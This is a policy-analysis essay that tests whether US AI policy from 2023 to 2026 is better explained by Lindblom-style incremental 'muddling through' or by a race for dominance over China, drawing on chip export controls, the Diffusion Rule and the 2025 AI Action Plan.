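# Muddling Through or a Race for Dominance: What Explains AI Policy from 2023 to 2026

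## The two readings and how a decision can test them

AI policy is the set of laws, orders, licences and public spending that governments use to influence who develops artificial intelligence, with what resources and under what rules. The United States and China, where companies build the most capable systems, adopted many such policies between 2023 and 2026. The US government restricted the sale of advanced computer chips to China and later relaxed some of these limits. President Biden ordered AI companies to report on the safety of their models, and President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office in 2025. Federal officials quarrelled with US states over who may regulate AI, and with one leading AI company over how the military may use its products. The Chinese government wrote rules for AI services at home and spent heavily on a domestic chip industry.

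There are two competing explanations of this record. One is that governments muddle through, adjusting existing policy a little at a time in response to immediate pressures, without first agreeing on a final goal. The other, the race reading, is that American decisions serve a single aim, dominance over China in AI, whether or not anyone wrote the strategy down. The dispute is about what explains the decisions, not whether they were wise.

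Much of the AI policy of this period concerns chips. An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable models when released, link tens of thousands of these chips in data centres, so access to chips limits what they can build. A government can restrict that access with an export control, a rule that forbids sending a product or technology abroad or requires a government licence to do so. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on chips, and officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments also review licence applications.

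BIS's default for licence applications matters as much as its list of controlled products. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses applications unless it finds a special reason to grant them. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application separately. By switching from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, BIS can open a market without removing any chips from the control list. Officials also worry about diversion, in which controlled chips reach a forbidden user through a third country or company. This gives them a reason to regulate sales even to countries that Washington does not consider rivals.

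### Muddling through as a method

The phrase "muddling through" comes from Charles Lindblom, who taught economics and political science at Yale. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) asked readers to imagine an administrator responsible for inflation policy. A textbook administrator would rank every relevant value, including full employment and the protection of small savings, and then compare all possible policies against that ranking, even the abolition of markets. Lindblom's other administrator picks one fairly simple goal, keeping prices level, tempers it with a few others and disregards most of the rest. According to a University of Utah course handout, *"Muddling Through"?*, the textbook official settles the ends before looking for means, while Lindblom's official chooses both together, neglects important outcomes and options, and relies on successive comparisons instead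 of theory.

Two years later Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, described the method more exactly. Its practitioners consider only politically relevant options, which usually differ a little from existing policy. They analyse only the points on which those options differ, consider only a few of the values that matter, and treat each choice as one in a series. Lindblom compared them to someone buying a car. The buyer compares the cars available instead of first deciding how much speed, status and comfort are worth and then looking for a car with that mixture. The buyer would struggle to describe these preferences except by pointing to the car bought and the cars rejected.

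This way of choosing lets people who want different things act together. In Lindblom's example, members of a group can agree on a sales tax for quite different reasons. Asking them to settle the reasons first would make agreement harder and might prevent it. Similarly, a chip rule could win support from an official who fears Chinese weapons, another who wants to protect American jobs, and a third who wants leverage in trade talks.

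Lindblom defended this method. The federal budget of the time ran to 2,000 pages, and he thought that no person or committee could make all the comparisons a comprehensive review required, and that trying harder might make matters worse. He thought the method could work because other people would take up whatever one official ignored, so policy would improve through trial, complaint and revision. He imagined a President who plans a large highway programme for defence and economic development, and overlooks toll-road owners, state governments and churches. The toll-road owners and the states speak up when the plan reaches Congress. The churches respond only years later, when they notice that their congregations have gone driving on Sunday, and then look for their own remedy. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment, meaning coordination among decision-makers who share no goal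 and may not even recognise a common problem.

In its strongest form, muddling through is a claim about what sensible people do with a problem too large for them. AI fits that description well because nobody in 2023 could say how capable the models of 2026 would be, how much military use they would have or how quickly Chinese companies would learn to make their own chips. An official who had to write a chip rule anyway would do well to start from last year's rule, change what had plainly gone wrong and expect to revise it again within the year.

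### Having no direction is a different charge

Scott Wallsten, an economist and president of the Technology Policy Institute, makes the harsher claim that the US government is already steering AI development through "a collection of unrelated decisions". He wrote *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* in 2026, a week after the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations for AI legislation. The recommendations did not cover the safety testing of frontier models or coordination with other countries on the risks of developing them. But the government had already decided which countries could buy the best chips. It had renamed the AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up to evaluate models, and changed its mission. It had designated Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company kept its restrictions on mass domestic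 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its data centre permits and energy policy also affected the pace of construction. Different officials took these decisions in response to different pressures, and Wallsten finds no framework that connects them.

Lindblom could have accepted almost all of that description and still rejected the complaint. He thought democratic government ordinarily works through separate officials answering separate pressures, and he did not believe that coordination needs a framework. The disagreement is about whether officials then correct their mistakes. If they muddle through in Lindblom's sense, an agency that overlooks a drawback of a rule soon hears about it and improves the next version. If they simply lack direction, contradictory measures can sit side by side for years and officials learn nothing from reversals. Lindblom conceded that this happens too,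 in a passage of the 1959 paper that the policy scholar Leslie Pal reproduces in *Assessing incrementalism* (2011), where he says that practical decision-makers sometimes follow no systematic method.

Wallsten's evidence supports the claim that no public document ties the decisions together. It is weaker evidence that nothing does, because the essay never considers whether competition with China might. The essay also introduces a proposal for a new research institution to study AI governance, and that proposal depends on the gap the essay describes.

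Later scholars have revised Lindblom's account in ways that matter for AI. Lindblom wrote of democracies that "policy does not move in leaps and bounds," a line that the newspaper columnist Robert Samuelson quoted with approval half a century later in *Budget deal ignores real issue*. Pal doubts that this gradualism follows from the limits of human reason. Officials who know little may still want to look decisive, see a whole system as broken and face few institutional obstacles, and under those conditions Pal expects large gambles about as often as small steps. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, whose work *Assessing incrementalism* also discusses, see policy as a process in which sudden shifts of attention interrupt periods of small adjustment. Pal adds that Lindblom assumed officials could reverse a mistake, and that research on path dependence, the way early choices narrow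 later ones, has cast doubt on this. In chip policy, for example, BIS can withdraw a licence but cannot recall chips already running in a data centre in Shenzhen.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that the theory has almost disappeared from scholarship as a complete strategy for making decisions. Its parts have done better, including searching close to the existing position, adapting through repeated trials and drawing on many minds. Bendor also finds that the evidence for Lindblom's two starting points, that individuals have mental limits and that conflicting preferences affect policy, has grown stronger since 1959. The theory therefore gives good grounds to expect officials to simplify and to disagree, but weaker grounds to expect every change to be small.

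### The race reading

An implicit strategy is an aim that an observer infers from officials' conduct. The officials may never have written it down and may even deny it. Inferring an aim this way is reasonable, and Lindblom similarly thought that observers should infer an official's preference for one state of society over another from the official's choices. But an observer can find an aim behind almost any completed series of choices. The inference therefore counts only if the aim rules something out and the officials kept to it even when that meant giving up something else they wanted.

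The case for the race reading begins with what American officials have said. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) criticize the idea of a race, but they also collect much of the evidence that it guides people in power. The White House opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI in a range of systems, said moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz wanted to "outrace" China in innovation, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that a country behind on AI would be behind on everything.

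The administration's actions match its words to some extent. Trump rescinded Biden's safety reporting order and within days told federal officials to change policies that might hold back AI development. The race reading also offers an answer to Wallsten, since it has the advantage of explaining most of the supposedly unrelated items on that list with a single aim. A government that believes it is in a race would remove obstacles to data centres, turn a safety institute towards other work, and have little patience with a supplier that limits what the military may do with its product.

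What officials say about a race deserves less weight than what they do. Arbel and Tokson also quote a technology lobbyist and the head of an industry association, who both invoked the race to support a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Anyone who wants lighter rules can cite competition with China, whatever their actual motive. Race talk is therefore common whether or not officials are racing.

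Export controls are harder to explain as part of a race for dominance, because Washington first tightened them and then, according to Wallsten, partly reversed them and added revenue-sharing arrangements. Whether the reversal is evidence against a race depends on how the race's supporters think the United States can win, and they disagree about that.

In the denial version, the United States wins by keeping advanced chips and models from China. On this view, AI is a military resource, more like a weapon than a commodity. Without enough good chips, Chinese companies would train weaker models, and train them later, so the American lead would last long enough to matter. Selling chips to China would give up that lead. Loosely controlled sales to third countries would do so more slowly, as some of the chips were diverted to China.

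The market version leads to the opposite advice. In this version, the United States wins by keeping the world, including China, dependent on American technology. Every chip that Nvidia sells in China pays for American research and takes a sale from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. It also keeps Chinese programmers working with American software. A ban gives that market to Chinese chipmakers, and the revenue helps them improve. On this view, the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China was part of the race for dominance.

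The distinction follows *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a guest commentary that AI Frontiers published on the day of the Action Plan. It contrasts treating AI like a nuclear weapon with treating it like oil, and places the Action Plan nearer to oil. It also describes a hybrid, in which a government sells AI abroad on conditions that bind the buyer to its side and shut its rival out. The commentary's example is the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The hybrid in effect denies China access and treats all other countries much as the oil view would, but with conditions.

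If the facts changed, an official could move from denial to the market version without giving up the race. AI Frontiers names three facts that ought to matter: how useful AI is for war compared with commerce, how far the best models stay ahead of their imitators, and how scarce American chips remain. If Huawei began mass-producing competitive chips, denial would achieve less and selling would give up less. A reversal that followed such news would fit the race reading, but one that followed a meeting with a chip company's chief executive would need a different explanation.

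### Nobody has said what winning means

Supporters of the race reading have to say what the race is for, but neither they nor the officials they describe have done so. The Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race. Arbel and Tokson answer that the space race could be won by planting a flag on the Moon, whereas AI has no point at which one side has won and both can stop.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead would last, because knowledge about AI spreads. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has also documented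 more direct copying, in which three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage lies in factories and in skills that nobody can learn from a paper. They argue that a lasting victory in military AI would require the winner to disable or subjugate the loser.

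The obvious exception is AI that improves itself. If each generation of models helped to build a better one, a small lead could compound until no rival could close it, and a race would have a finish line. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electricity will set the final limits. They may be wrong, but what officials believe matters more for explaining American policy than who is right. An official who expects self-improving AI has a finish line in mind, even if they have never named it in public.

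Washington could still be racing without a clear finish line, since people also chase goals that make no sense, but the lack of one makes the claim harder to test. If winning can mean military supremacy, market share or a larger circle of allies, then refusing to sell a chip, selling it and selling it with conditions all count as advancing the race. AI Frontiers also concludes that the talk of victory hides a lack of agreement, with American factions competing for control from one decision to the next. That is very close to Lindblom's group that agrees on the sales tax, since officials with incompatible ideas of victory can all support a plan called "Winning the Race".

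### What each reading predicts

The remedy for an explanation that bends is to fix its predictions before looking at the decisions.

| What to watch | Race reading | Muddling through |
|---|---|---|
| Burdens on developers | No measure slows American developers more than Chinese ones | Burdens land wherever the latest incident or complaint pointed |
| Talent, energy and research money | The government increases all three | Agencies with different aims raise some and cut others |
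| Chip rules | One version, denial or market, governs them throughout | Small steps away from the existing rule, in either direction |
| Timing | Changes follow news about China's progress | Changes follow shocks and complaints of any kind |
| Old rules | Officials repeal or rewrite whatever stands in the way | Officials leave old rules half in force |

The rows differ in how strongly they test the two readings. More electricity for data centres is weak evidence of a race, because a government that merely liked economic growth would want it too. Cuts to university research, or obstacles for foreign engineers who want to work in California, would be much stronger evidence against a race, because a racing government would badly want both the research and the engineers. The burden on developers is the strongest test, because a measure that held American companies back while leaving Chinese ones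 free would most clearly contradict the race reading. A few clear cases of this would outweigh many speeches in support of that reading.

That test is harder to apply if American advances leak to China within months, because a measure that speeds up American developers then speeds up Chinese ones too, and a restriction that looks like a handicap might protect the lead. It is fairest to judge officials' intentions by the effects they could reasonably expect when they acted. A rule that keeps a powerful model out of foreign hands may cost its American developer a lot of revenue and still be an attempt to stay ahead of China.

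Muddling through is also hard to test because "small" is vague. Pal declines to define big and small decisions, and a defender of Lindblom can always describe a large change as several small ones. A workable standard is whether officials amended the existing text or discarded its basic design. Timing separates the two readings only when a shock has nothing to do with China, such as a domestic accident or an American company's complaint about lost sales. A Chinese breakthrough doesn't separate them because it is both a shock and news about the race.

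### How much a single decision can show

Suppose the US government must decide whether to allow a sale of advanced chips to China. The probabilities below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

| Explanation | Probability of a sale | Probability of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Denial version | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Market version | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Race reading, either version with equal weight | 0.35 | 0.65 |
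| Muddling through | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The third row is the average of the two above it (half of 0.10 plus half of 0.60 is 0.35). The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event favours one explanation over another. It is the event's probability under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means the event favours neither explanation, and a ratio of 10 would be strong evidence for the first.

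If the government allows the sale, the ratio is 0.40/0.35, or about 1.14 in favour of muddling through. Someone who began with even odds between the readings would move to 53 per cent for muddling through. If the government refuses, the ratio is 0.65/0.60, or about 1.08 in favour of the race reading, and the same person would move to 52 per cent for the race. Either decision would tell a careful reader very little about what Washington is after, even though a newspaper could present it as proof.

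The race reading gains so little support because it accommodates both outcomes. The denial version alone would gain by a factor of 1.5 over muddling through from a refusal (0.90/0.60) and lose by a factor of 4 from a sale (0.40/0.10). A sale would also favour the market version over the denial version by six to one. With these numbers, a decision about chips gives good evidence of which race the United States might be running, but very little evidence that it is running one at all.

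A sequence of decisions can distinguish the two readings better than a single decision can. Suppose the government makes two decisions some years apart, and the race reading commits it to one version for both, though an observer does not know which. On the race reading, a refusal followed by a sale then has a probability of 0.165: half of 0.90 × 0.10 plus half of 0.40 × 0.60. If muddling officials decide each case afresh, the same sequence has a probability of 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24. The ratio favours muddling through by about 1.45, more than either decision could alone. Two refusals would favour the race reading by about 1.35. The figure of 1.45 somewhat overstates the support for muddling through, because officials who start from the existing rule will reverse themselves less often than officials who start afresh. Even so, consistency across decisions is more informative than any single decision,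 which is why the prediction that one version governs the chip rules throughout matters so much.

This test works only if the decisions are separate. Suppose a president announces that a chip may go to China, BIS writes the rule and grants a licence, and the company ships the chips. Anyone who scored these as four sales would multiply four ratios of 1.14 and report about 1.7 from a single decision. Once the president has decided, the later steps are equally likely on every reading, so they don't help distinguish between the readings. If a later step fails to happen, that is informative, because muddling through predicts unfinished policies, such as an announcement that produces no rule for a year or a rule under which BIS grants no licences.

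Likelihood ratios also compare explanations that exclude each other, but the two readings, as people usually state them, can both be true of the same government, because muddling through concerns method and the race reading concerns aim. Officials who badly want to beat China may not know how, and may proceed by small adjustments, complaints and reversals. For the two readings to compete, muddling through has to include the claim that officials share no settled aim. The direction of their steps is then more important evidence than the size. Officials who were muddling through a race would make mistakes, reverse decisions and leave old rules in place, but they would not knowingly hold American developers back to serve some other purpose while Chinese companies caught up.

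## Biden's chip controls, from October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

In a speech in Washington on 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States now aimed to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said the government had previously used a "sliding scale" and been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as staying several generations ahead, which is closer to the earlier policy than to the one he announced.

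A government that aims for a lead of two generations can leave its rules alone once it has that lead. But an official who took the goal of the largest possible lead literally would look for something to tighten every year, because the lead could always be larger.

Biden had approved the controls months before the speech. *Walling Off China* (2025), for which The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that work on controls for chipmaking equipment began during the presidential transition and that Biden signed off on the whole plan by early 2022. Officials still had to decide when to act. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, then its most powerful chip, and they wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with military exercises around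 the island. One former official said the exercises made work on the controls more urgent but did not cause it. That month, officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

### A limit with two conditions

Earlier controls had mostly targeted named customers. The first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and BIS blacklisted 28 Chinese organisations linked to supercomputing and weapons between 2015 and 2021. But an unlisted company could buy a chip and pass it on. BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, that China's merging of civilian and military research made it hard to tell which purchases were for military use. It therefore restricted sales of the chips to all buyers in China, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied. The same rule restricted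 chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.

The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

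The rule included a condition on data exchange because the chips that train a large model constantly pass results to each other, so slow links hold back the whole cluster. But a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below one of the two thresholds. For example, a chip with a score of 8,000, far above the limit, would have needed no licence under this test if its links carried 599 gigabytes per second.

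Nvidia soon modified the A100 and H100 into two chips of this kind for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that Nvidia designed its China chips around the limit on interconnect speed. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek relied on H800s for its V3 model and for R1, its competitor to OpenAI's o1.

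### Catching the H800

By June 2023 the administration was already considering broader limits, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023). The Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed still letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The Wire China reports that the White House and the three other departments involved rejected the idea.

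BIS released the revision on 17 October 2023. As it explained in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, it dropped the condition about links, so the controls now covered any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more, including the H800. BIS also added a second test, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips that scored at least 1,600 now needed a licence if their density was 5.92 or more. Without this test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips, each scoring below 4,800.

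BIS created a second band below these limits. One part of it covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 and had a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter. A seller had to notify the government before exporting one of these chips to China, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. If a designer cut a chip's score to 4,700 and kept its area at 800 square millimetres, its density would be about 5.9, just inside the lower band. To escape both bands with that score, the designer would have to spread the circuits over more than 2,900 square millimetres.

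Chinese companies had also been able to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. The revision required a BIS licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which stayed under the new limits. Biden's officials never banned it, though they later said they would have done so eventually.

### Memory, machines and third countries

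In December 2024 BIS limited Chinese purchases of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The 2022 formula had expressly left out traffic between a chip and its memory, and a Chinese company could still design its own processor and buy the memory elsewhere. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington controls goods made abroad with American technology, to cover advanced chipmaking machines from anywhere. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make many of those machines, received exemptions. Both had agreed in January 2023 to follow the American controls, but never went as far as Washington wanted.

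The Diffusion Rule followed on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Officials feared that Chinese companies were getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In 2023 BIS had required licences for exports to some third countries but presumed it would approve them. The new rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

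Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* sets out the three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the caps. About 120 countries, among them the Gulf states, faced a national limit on the number of chips they could buy, as well as limits on the chips' power. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not buy any. The rule also created authorisations for approved data centres and controlled the export of the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models. Most of these requirements were to apply after 120 days, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before that deadline.

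The gaps stayed open for very different periods.

| Gap | Opened | Closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips with slow links, such as the H800 | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| High-bandwidth memory and foreign-made machines | October 2022 | December 2024, with exemptions | 26 months |
| Purchases through third countries | October 2022 | January 2025, on paper | 27 months |
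| The H20 | October 2023 | Not under Biden | At least 15 months |

### Small steps in one direction

Much of this looks like Lindblom's method. BIS issued the chip rules as interim rules and asked for comments, including on whether to change the scope of the 2022 controls. It kept the score of 4,800 and changed the parts of the rules around it that had failed. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, told The Wire China that officials did their best with the information they had, and that new information created a "need to constantly update".

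But Lindblom's method does not predict the direction of the revisions. Officials with no settled aim should sometimes loosen a rule when the companies it hurts complain. Nvidia lobbied against the controls for two years, and the three largest American makers of chip equipment sent letters to Congress and the agencies, yet each major revision tightened the controls. The invented probabilities used earlier for chip sales give a sense of how much this counts. Under the race reading, the probability of four refusals in a row to loosen the controls is about 0.34 (half of 0.90⁴ plus half of 0.40⁴). Under muddling through it is 0.13 (0.60⁴), a ratio of 2.6 in favour of the race. That ratio is too high, because each rule built on the last and the four decisions were not independent. If only the original ban and its extension to the whole world count as separate decisions, the ratio falls back to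 1.35.

The rejected A800 proposal is better evidence of a settled purpose than the count. Commerce proposed a small step back towards the old position, with the support of the country's leading chip company, and the other departments refused. Officials who were merely adjusting to pressure could easily have accepted that compromise. In *A Strategy of Extraction*, Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2026), a political scientist at Indiana University, likewise argues that Biden's team had a clearly stated objective, the largest possible lead, and pursued it through regular consultation among departments and unusually detailed rules.

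The controls were less strict than their aim implied. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its sales fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Someone familiar with the equipment makers' lobbying said that the companies had persuaded many officials to prefer narrow, targeted rules, and had kept a lot of Chinese business as a result. Raimondo, whose department wrote the controls, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". Like the supporters of Lindblom's sales tax, members of Biden's government could agree on a rule without agreeing on its purpose. They pursued the largest lead that the departments could agree on, and the H20 shows that this was some way short of what was possible.

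A narrower aim than leading in AI would also explain the tightening. The published rules cite China's weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance as reasons for the controls. A government that cared only about those things would also have closed each gap as it found it. The chip rules alone cannot show which aim the government had, because armies and chatbot companies can use the same chips.

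### What officials said about the aim

The national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024 had much broader aims than keeping chips from the Chinese military. Sullivan presented it at the National War College on 24 October in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), describing three lines of effort: securing American leadership in AI, using AI for national security, and building partnerships abroad. Biden used the memorandum to speed up visas for foreign AI specialists, seek more power plants for data centres and make threats to the American AI sector a top intelligence priority. Sullivan said that American companies had given the country a lead "that we want to extend", and promised to support them as they competed with Huawei for customers around the world.

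This fits the prediction that a government racing for dominance will try to increase talent, energy and research money together, except that Congress did not fully fund the research the White House wanted. Sullivan complained that federal funding for non-defence research had fallen significantly that year, and that Congress had not funded the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The White House also had climate goals, so it required the new power plants to be clean.

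Biden's officials also emphasised China in private. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China" and that they had calculated every move to stop China from getting ahead. But these officials were in their last days in office and had a record to defend, and a threat from China was the best defence of a new rule that put limits on chip sales to 120 other countries. Biden's earlier instructions are harder to dismiss as an excuse. Four people with knowledge of them told The Wire China that he had asked for narrow, "surgical" chip controls, but that on economic and technological competition with China more broadly he said, "Go for the jugular."

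Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the Diffusion Rule, described the difficulty of turning such an instruction into policy. He said that having more American technology abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but that tighter limits leave markets Chinese companies could fill. The first concern belongs to the denial version of the race reading and the second to the market version, and Horowitz treated them as two risks to balance. The Diffusion Rule gave more weight to keeping the technology from China. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule on market grounds, saying it would undermine American leadership.

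### Safety rules in a race without a finish line

The Biden administration also wanted safety testing, and a 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report on theirs. By the test set out earlier, this is evidence against a race, because the requirement applied to American companies but not Chinese ones.

In the October 2024 speech, Sullivan argued that safety would help the country move faster. He said that people are slow to adopt systems they do not trust, and compared AI to the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run at higher speeds. He offered no evidence that AI works the same way, and the argument suited an administration that wanted both safety and speed. But whether officials believed the argument matters more for explaining policy than whether it was right. Those who believed it could support testing without thinking that they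 were giving anything up to China.

Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, offers a different explanation in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), arguing that Biden's team saw AI as a race that the United States could lead but not necessarily win. If the race has no finish, it makes little sense to sacrifice safety for a few months' advantage, because the country will still have to live with the technology afterward. It makes more sense to slow the rival, protect the lead and deal with the dangers that both countries face. American and Chinese officials did meet in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and later that year Biden and Xi agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike.

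The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further and concludes that the Biden team's objective was "not dominance, but competitive coexistence", which meant keeping American advantages while avoiding war. This fairly describes the whole relationship with China, but it fits chip policy less well. A country that wants to avoid war has to limit how it competes, but it can still seek a large lead. In chips, officials wanted the largest lead they could get, and they did not offer to end the controls in return for any degree of Chinese restraint.

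Some officials may have had a finish line in mind after all, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, important members of the administration came to worry that AGI was near and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, likewise cite reports that wanting an AGI lead over China partly motivated both the chip controls and the Diffusion Rule. It cannot have been the whole motive, since Biden approved the first controls before ChatGPT was released. Sullivan did not commit the government to that forecast. In his October 2024 speech, he told officers to prepare both for AI that improves explosively within the decade and for AI that soon levels off. Staying as far ahead as possible is a reasonable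 policy for a government that does not know whether there is a finish line, but it gives officials no way to tell when they have succeeded. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that to prevail against China, Washington "needs a clear definition of success".

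## America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and what was done with it

The Trump administration published its own definition of success in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration wanted American chips, models and applications to become the world's standard, with allies building on them. By this definition, a country could win without withholding anything from its rival, provided enough of the world used its technology.

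Trump asked for the plan in Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025. The order called for the United States to keep its dominance in AI and, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, gave officials 180 days to write the plan. They invited public suggestions, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that in March no major technology company dared to propose letting China have leading American hardware. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction with David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. On 23 July, the day the plan came out, Trump also signed executive orders on data-centre permits, AI exports and what he regarded as ideological bias in AI models.

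America's AI Action Plan groups its recommendations under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The recommendations are unnumbered, and published counts range from about 90 to 103. Most name a department to lead the work.

### China in the text

America's AI Action Plan is about a race, but it contains very little about China, the other competitor. The words "China" and "Chinese" appear five times in the body and never in the introduction. The plan proposes testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, compares the two countries' power grids, and objects to Chinese influence on international standards. It refers to unnamed adversaries more than a dozen times.

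In *Experts React* (2025), a collection of responses from the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Pearl found only two "relatively offhand" mentions of China in the plan and the executive orders. He still thought China was the main reason the administration wanted dominance. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* counts three substantive references and also treats China as the obvious competitor. The low count is weak evidence against the race reading, because Washington already knew who the adversary was, and the administration had reason to be tactful while negotiating with Beijing over trade.

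The proposals are better evidence than the word count. On chips, the White House wanted to deny computing power to foreign adversaries. Commerce and intelligence officials would work together to find diverted chips and check more buyers in countries where diversion was likely. They would also explore using location verification features, which show whether a chip has reached a forbidden country. The White House proposed new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Existing controls covered the main machines but left out many components. If allies sold China what American companies could not, Washington would threaten them with tariffs and the foreign direct product rule.

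The same pillar contains a plan to sell as much American AI as possible to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. Groups of companies would offer "full-stack" packages, from hardware and models to applications. The White House argued that countries which could not buy from the United States would turn to its rivals. It made a similar case for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It wanted the leading ones to be American because they might become global standards in business and research, but it left each developer to decide whether to release a model this way.

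The plan therefore applies the denial version of the race reading to China and the market version to America's partners. It resembles the Diffusion Rule without the caps on how many chips most countries could buy. But it includes no way for officials to choose between the two aims when they conflict. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* points out that the administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China a week before the plan, and finds little guidance in the plan on how to weigh Nvidia's market share there against the benefits of denial.

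America's AI Action Plan said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid, and that dominance in AI depended on changing this. It proposed exempting more data-centre work from environmental review, opening federal land to builders, keeping old power plants running and connecting new ones faster. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate American frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons development, and to examine foreign models for hidden security flaws.

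### A declared aim or a list of projects

The plan is evidence against the view that American officials had no settled aim. In Lindblom's account, officials choose ends and means together, but the plan states an end, divides it into three parts and assigns the work. Kratsios told a House committee in January 2026 that the White House was coordinating the work across the government. His testimony counters Wallsten's complaint that no framework connects the administration's decisions. The aim also explains why the government would relax permits at home, sell AI to allies and look for smuggled chips at the same time.

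But a slogan about a race can cover almost any list of projects. The plan's recommendations include tax guidance for companies that train their staff in AI, a benchmark for detecting deepfakes in court, and a possible programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. The White House defended the genome programme as a source of training data for biological models, but an agency that already wanted such a programme would have found the race a convenient justification. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* describes the American plan as a list of recommendations that officials would have to negotiate with other agencies and levels of government, some of which disagreed with them.

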